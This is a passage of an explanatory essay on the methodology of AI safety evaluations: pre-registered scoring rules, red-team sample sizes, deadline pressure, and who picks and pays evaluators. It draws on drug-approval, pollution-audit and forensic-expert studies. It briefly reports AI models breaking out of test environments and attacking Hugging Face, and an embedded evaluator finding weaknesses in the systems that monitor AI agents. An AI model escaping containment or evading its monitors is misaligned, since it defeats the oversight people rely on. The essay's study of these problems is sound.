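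The 2-point margin didn't specify how to combine the tests. One of the two apparently harmless scaffolds added a critic that reviewed the model's answers. It raised the truthfulness score by 4.1 points and lowered the bias score by 7.6, so averaging hid a substantial loss. This scaffold would pass if a developer had registered "the average must not fall by more than 2 points", but fail if the same limit applied to each test. Across the separate tests, only 4 of 12 comparisons met the 2-point standard. Registering a rule lets people argue about it before they know whom it favours, though the rule may still be a bad one.

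Software scored about 81% of the answers by comparing them with an answer key, so those scores involved no opinion that could be biased. An automated judge scored the other 11,622, which were responses to requests that a model should either answer or refuse. Before the judge saw them, a program removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced each response.

### When the scoring rule reverses the finding

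An earlier version of the paper had scored refusals differently, by searching for keywords. This was a departure from its own registration. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gringras went back to the registered judge and compared the two on five exploratory findings. Four of them have simple numbers:

| Finding | Keyword search | Registered judge |
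|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate steps that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

The fifth finding was an apparent division of the models into three types of safety behaviour, which held for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones. Only the finding about harmless requests was much the same under both methods. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated the other four, partly because it misclassified long-winded reasoning as partial compliance.

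These errors mostly made the models look less safe. A developer using keyword scoring might see a leak rate of 39.3% a month before a launch, then switch to a judge that gives a rate of 4.4%. The switch would be correct, but it would look just like explaining away bad news. Registering the judge beforehand would let the developer show that the launch did not influence the choice.

Smaller choices can also change a result. One scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 if they were left out. Scores differed more between question formats. In a separate experiment, five models avoided sycophancy in 33.7% of their answers to multiple-choice questions about opinions, compared with 53.3% when they answered the same questions in their own words. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the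 open-ended one. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the format or the scoring could have caused the gap. Either way, a developer free to choose between the versions afterwards could choose which model looked safer.

Registering a scoring rule does not show that it is accurate. On a sample of 3,451 records, a second automated judge, Opus 4.6, gave the same verdict as the registered one 94.7% of the time. In a much smaller check, GPT-5.2 agreed with it only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

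A pre-registered plan doesn't catch faulty scoring software either. In a side experiment, a program looking for the letter of a multiple-choice answer mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. The gap between two commercial scaffolds appeared to be 48 points, but fell to 15 after the error was corrected. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

### What an honest departure looks like

The registered plan was also wrong about what one test measured. The questions intended to test sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism, so they measured the model's knowledge rather than whether it flatters people.

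Gringras registered an addendum with new questions that did put social pressure on the model. The study still reports the 12,000 results from the original questions, relabelled as a check on whether scaffolds damage factual recall. Readers can therefore see the original plan, why it changed and what the abandoned test found. But data collection had already begun with the old questions, so readers have to trust that early results did not influence the replacement.

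The paper lists nine departures from the registration. The final version resolves four by returning to the registered method. One of the other five is a configuration error that limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), although the plan had allowed scaffold answers to be twice that long. The limit could have cut some scaffold answers short and made the scaffolds look worse.

A second registered experiment departed further from its plan. The plan required new questions, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests. Gringras calls the results descriptive rather than confirmatory. A developer that broke its own plan could limit its claims in the same way. For example, if a company changed a survey halfway through that was meant to rule out a threshold, it could publish the answers without counting them towards a rule-out.

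### Registering what a red-team result would mean

Red teams often report that they found no harmful behaviour, and leave the reader to decide how reassuring that is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes that developers register which kinds of harm they will test for, what rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the prompts and what decision each result will lead to.

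As in the earlier example of a failure in one of every 500 runs, a short test can easily miss a rare harm. To keep the chance of missing it below 5%, a developer needs

- 299 prompts if the rate is 1 in 100
- 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000
- 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That bound is useful for a common, minor harm but of little use for a rare catastrophe. A plan could state beforehand that 520 harmless answers will support this bound and no stronger claim.

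Kaur also connects the number of prompts to what is at stake. Suppose a company thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should then release only if the test shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of p and "safe" means half that rate, the number of clean answers it needs is roughly

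n ≈ ln(100) / (p / 2)

The exact figure is 915 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 9,204 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, and a company that sets it after a clean run of 915 prompts will be tempted to decide that about 100 is right.

The plan also has to define what counts as one trial. A hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last response, are one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, gave four harmful results out of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that this leaves the rate per response unknown, even though users receive individual responses.

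Kaur offers calculations and a proposal but does not test whether registration leads to better decisions. The proposed deadline is also too late to prevent drift, because it only requires registration before the deployment decision, and a company could write its criteria after the results are in. The criteria would need to be registered before anyone has seen a result.

Publishing a plan for a dangerous test might reveal how to measure progress on a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that government AI safety institutes keep such plans in repositories with restricted access and have independent reviewers check the method before data collection starts. Its proposal is for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help.

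They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a study that is too small will rarely find a difference. They want researchers to show that any effect lies inside limits set beforehand, as Gringras did with the 2-point margin. To avoid missing a real danger, they recommend a study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. But large studies with human participants can take months, and a company about to launch may not want to wait.

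### A plan for a survey of 16 people

A staff survey is small enough to plan on one page. The invented plan below is for a question like the one Anthropic asked about Claude Opus 4.6.

1. **Sample.** The company draws 16 names at random from staff who have used the model for at least 40 hours.
2. **Wording.** "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher here, given three months of work on its tools?" The survey does not mention a safety level, a launch or what the company expects.
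3. **Exclusions.** There are none, and a missing answer counts as 50% or more.
4. **Follow-up.** If anyone finds the question unclear, all 16 people get the same written explanation and answer again. The second answers count, and the company publishes both sets.
5. **Combination.** Good results on other tests can't cancel the survey.
6. **Conclusion.** If at least a quarter of the answers are 50% or more, the company has not ruled out the threshold and applies the stricter protections. If fewer are, it still needs other evidence for a rule-out.

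Suppose the answers, in percent, are 80, 70, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 2 and 1. Five of the 16 are 50% or more. That is more than a quarter, so the company has not ruled out the threshold.

Now suppose a manager ignores the plan and talks only to those five people. Three of them lower their answers below 50%, which leaves two, and the company announces that the model is below the threshold. If the manager had gone back to all 16, the same three people would have lowered their answers, but the people who said 45% and one of those who said 20% might have raised theirs above 50%.

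| Answers used | 50% or more | Result under the plan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | Not ruled out |
| Only the five high answers rechecked | 2 of 16 | Survey no longer prevents a rule-out |
| All 16 answers rechecked | 4 of 16 | Not ruled out |

Those second answers are convenient for the argument, but chance alone would often have the same effect. People rarely give exactly the same percentage twice. Suppose each of the five has a 40% chance of dropping below 50% when asked again, and each of the other 11 has an 18% chance of rising to 50% or more. On average two people move down and two move up, so asking everyone leaves the expected count at five. If the manager asks only the five, the chance that at least four of them stay at 50% or more is

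0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 34%

The one-sided check therefore erases the result about two times in three, even if the manager pressures no one. Asking everyone again brings the count below four only 19% of the time. Those reversals are random variation, which could just as easily have raised a count of three to four.

To avoid needing a second round, the company can try out the question on a few people who won't be in the sample, fix whatever confuses them and discard their answers. Gringras similarly discarded a pilot of about 5% of the cases, which was run only to check that the software worked.

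A written rule also lets the company calculate how often it will go wrong. If the 16 people are a random sample from a much larger group, the chance of triggering the rule depends on how many people in that group would answer 50% or more:

| Share of the group who would answer 50% or more | Rule needs four such answers | Rule needs two such answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 49% |
| 25% | 60% | 94% |
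| 40% | 93% | 99.7% |

With a rule of four, the survey would have a 40% chance of missing a group in which a quarter of the staff are worried. With a rule of two, it would seldom miss such a group, but it would also trigger half the time when only a tenth of the staff are worried. Neither rule is obviously right. A company that chooses between them before the survey has to weigh those two errors, because it doesn't yet know, as it would afterwards, which rule lets it launch.

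A more serious weakness of the plan, which Anthropic's survey shares, is that 16 answers of 40% would not trigger it. The company writes the plan before it collects the answers, so a reviewer could point this out in time for the company to add a second trigger, such as an average above 10%. The company also publishes percentages, so anyone who disagrees with its rule can apply a stricter one to the same answers.

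Pre-registered scoring rules can't correct the answers they score. If all 16 people know that the model ships in June and read its results a little too generously, their percentages will be too low before the rules are applied. Neutral wording avoids reminding them of the launch, but only blinding would keep them from knowing about it.

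## Whether procedure is enough when the developer sets the date and picks the rater

Blinding, fixed criteria and pre-registered scoring change how raters judge evidence. They don't give raters more time to collect it, and they don't stop a developer from hiring evaluators who are likely to be lenient. Some critics think the time allowed and the choice of evaluator matter more than the scoring. Their best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in India, where changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors cut false passes by about 80%. No similar experiment on AI evaluators seems to exist.

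### Decisions made just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then introduced deadlines, which came to be six months for the most urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Those drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe new warnings.

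They note that everyone notices a missed deadline, and it can cost the agency money, whereas a poor decision may go unnoticed for years. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that haste causes harm late in the review, when staff settle the label warnings and the risk-management plan. At OpenAI, the judgement about safeguards also comes late, after the panel has rated what the model can do.

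A related 2008 article by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already provoked debate among political scientists and FDA officials. The 2012 study covers a longer period but is still observational. Difficult drugs may reach the deadline more often because they take longer to review, and they may also cause more problems afterwards.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) finds that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, dates that are unrelated to how long a review has lasted. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.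 An even spread would put about 8% in the whole month.

There is no obvious reason why reviews of difficult drugs would finish just before Christmas, so difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation here. But regulators may choose which reviews to finish before a holiday, and that choice isn't random.

Drug companies don't appoint the FDA's reviewers, so these studies suggest that a deadline can do harm even when the rater is independent. The studies don't show whether reviewers read the evidence more generously near a deadline or just read less of it. Only more generous reading would be drift, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o.

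### How long outside testers get

A Substack author, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists how long outside evaluators had with new models. These are some of the recent entries:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
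| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind, which is longer than any period in the table. METR first received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and gave OpenAI preliminary results about three weeks later.

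miclchen compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only parts of it. It includes only tests whose length is public, so it may not be typical of the industry. A week may also be plenty for an evaluator who is rerunning an existing set of tests.

Procedure wasn't enough when Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, looked at Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first version of the model on January 24, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it declined to give any formal assessment. This was an honest response to a short window, but it left the public with one fewer outside opinion.

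The invented safety scale, with its pass mark of 60 and standard deviation of 5 points, gives a rough idea of how a short test compares with a biased rater. Suppose that all of the random error comes from limited testing and that a full test takes four weeks. Error of this kind shrinks with the square root of the amount of testing, so a one-week test would have a standard deviation of

5 × √4 = 10 points

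| Score the model merits | Chance of passing: four weeks, no drift | One week, no drift | Four weeks, drift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| 54 | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 57 | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Cutting the test to one week does more harm than 3 points of drift if the model deserves a score below 54, but less harm if it deserves a score between 54 and the pass mark. On these assumptions, critics who worry about short tests are right about the worst models, where a wrong pass matters most, but wrong about borderline ones.

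A shorter test also makes good models fail more often. A model that merits a rating of 63 would pass 62% of the time instead of 73%, so its developer has some reason to want a longer test. That reason disappears if raters pass a model whenever they find nothing bad, because a shorter test then only makes passing easier.

A developer's own staff also have to work to the launch date. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

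A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI was committed to safety and took any concerns seriously. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, though it says it saw the messages itself. The employees were complaining about security during the tests, and the article doesn't suggest that anyone asked them for a softer rating, but it does suggest that executives put the launch date ahead of a request from people close to the tests.

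### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors used fixed criteria, comparing each pollutant with a legal limit, and reported in a standard format. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

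Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested new audit rules in a two-year experiment with the regulator. Near the end, they sent technical staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at some of the factories still under the old rules. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat measurements, 59% were over the limit and 19% were in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

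Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Under the old rules, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

The new rules applied to about half of 473 factories, which the researchers had chosen at random at the start:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
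2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from the engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited factories under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a passing reading under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. The factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to get more accurate reports.

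Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just within the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would attract business even with spot checks. Without spot checks, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

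The auditors knew throughout what result the factory wanted, so the experiment shows that changing the conditions can make reports much more accurate without blinding anybody. The old system shows that a fixed numerical limit can fail when the audited company picks the auditor. Both findings strongly support the critics who care most about conditions.

How well the remedy would work for AI is less certain. Most of the false readings in Gujarat appear to have been fabricated, whereas a safety rater may misjudge a model in good faith. The researchers could also check an auditor's figure by measuring the same chimney again, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator can rescore the same transcripts, but this produces another opinion rather than a measurement of the true danger. Random assignment also needs a large supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms working in the first year,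 and far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model.

Some evidence suggests that pay affects ratings that involve more judgement. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

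### Telling experts which side hired them

In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often testify about how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Experts for the prosecution may see more danger than experts for the defence, but this doesn't show that being hired changed their minds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts they have reason to believe will support their side.

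In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues used deception to separate these explanations. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two established risk-assessment instruments. According to Frontline, there were four case files, and the experts who thought they were working for the defence gave lower risk scores.

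No lawyer had picked these experts for their opinions, and they all used the same instruments. Believing that they were working for one side was still enough to bias them, though the instruments may have limited the bias.

The researchers later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still couldn't see their own bias. The entrepreneurs and business students in the other experiments also couldn't tell how biased they had been.

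An evaluator hired by an AI developer might likewise lean towards the release the developer expects, even for a flat fee. The comparison has limits, because a court case has two opposing sides and many experts see their job as helping one of them, whereas a developer may want an evaluator to find faults before its customers do. But Murrie's result gives another reason to consider a central pool like Gujarat's. Evaluators hired by an independent body might feel they were working for that body and not for the developer.

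### The terms AI evaluators work under

AI evaluators have no central pool like Gujarat's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what becomes public.

Publication is the best documented of these. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review of its February Risk Report and, to its credit, did not, but an unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes. Reuters reported similar pressure in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two nonprofits changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions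 had been removed. But they also said that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

That investigation was one of two early trials of embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood later spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. According to Reuters, they were originally going to spend two days there. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on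 the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps.

In September, the chief executives of both companies committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One person said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8.

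The two companies gave different answers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | Evaluators it has worked with before decide their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish | It is not seeking approval rights over the full text |
| What the company keeps | The right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators | The right to redact confidential information |
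| What readers can learn | Not stated | Evaluators can disclose whether there were major redactions |

Anthropic also said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Its exception for new evaluators matters because it has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters does not say whether Faculty counts as new. A right of approval would give Anthropic the most influence over a new firm, which has no reputation with Anthropic yet and presumably wants to be invited back.

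OpenAI's terms leave less room for control, but a redaction can still remove a finding. One person told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest a narrow right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions, so a reader would at least know if something important was missing.

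Another measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but could make an evaluator more dependent on a single client, a danger that Brundage and colleagues saw in financial auditing.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed a law in September that lets evaluators apply for official recognition as independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. A bill in Congress would require an assessment by licensed organisations every six months.

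Licensing auditors or making audits compulsory changes less than the Gujarat experiment did if the developer still chooses among the licensed firms. Gujarat's auditors were already officially certified before the experiment. The proposal closest to the spot checks comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

### What an outside evaluator still knows

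Better terms can change who rates a model, how long they have and what the public gets to read, but they don't stop the rater from knowing that the company expects a release. Embedding evaluators in the company may make this knowledge harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues include staff meetings and internal messaging channels in what an embedded evaluator could access. An evaluator with that access will probably learn the launch date, who is keen on it and what a delay would cost.

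They also recommend that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This would give evaluators more time and make their work less dependent on any one launch. But evaluators who spend months in a developer's office get to know the staff and may come to share their hopes for a model. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, visited each factory for about a day, three times a year.

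An evaluation organisation could have its embedded staff collect the evidence and have colleagues who had not heard the launch plan rate it. The embedded staff would still choose what the raters saw. Security rules could make this harder, since one of the protections Charnock and colleagues describe is a limit on what evaluators may take off the premises. The raters might have to work in a separate room at the company, away from the staff preparing the launch.
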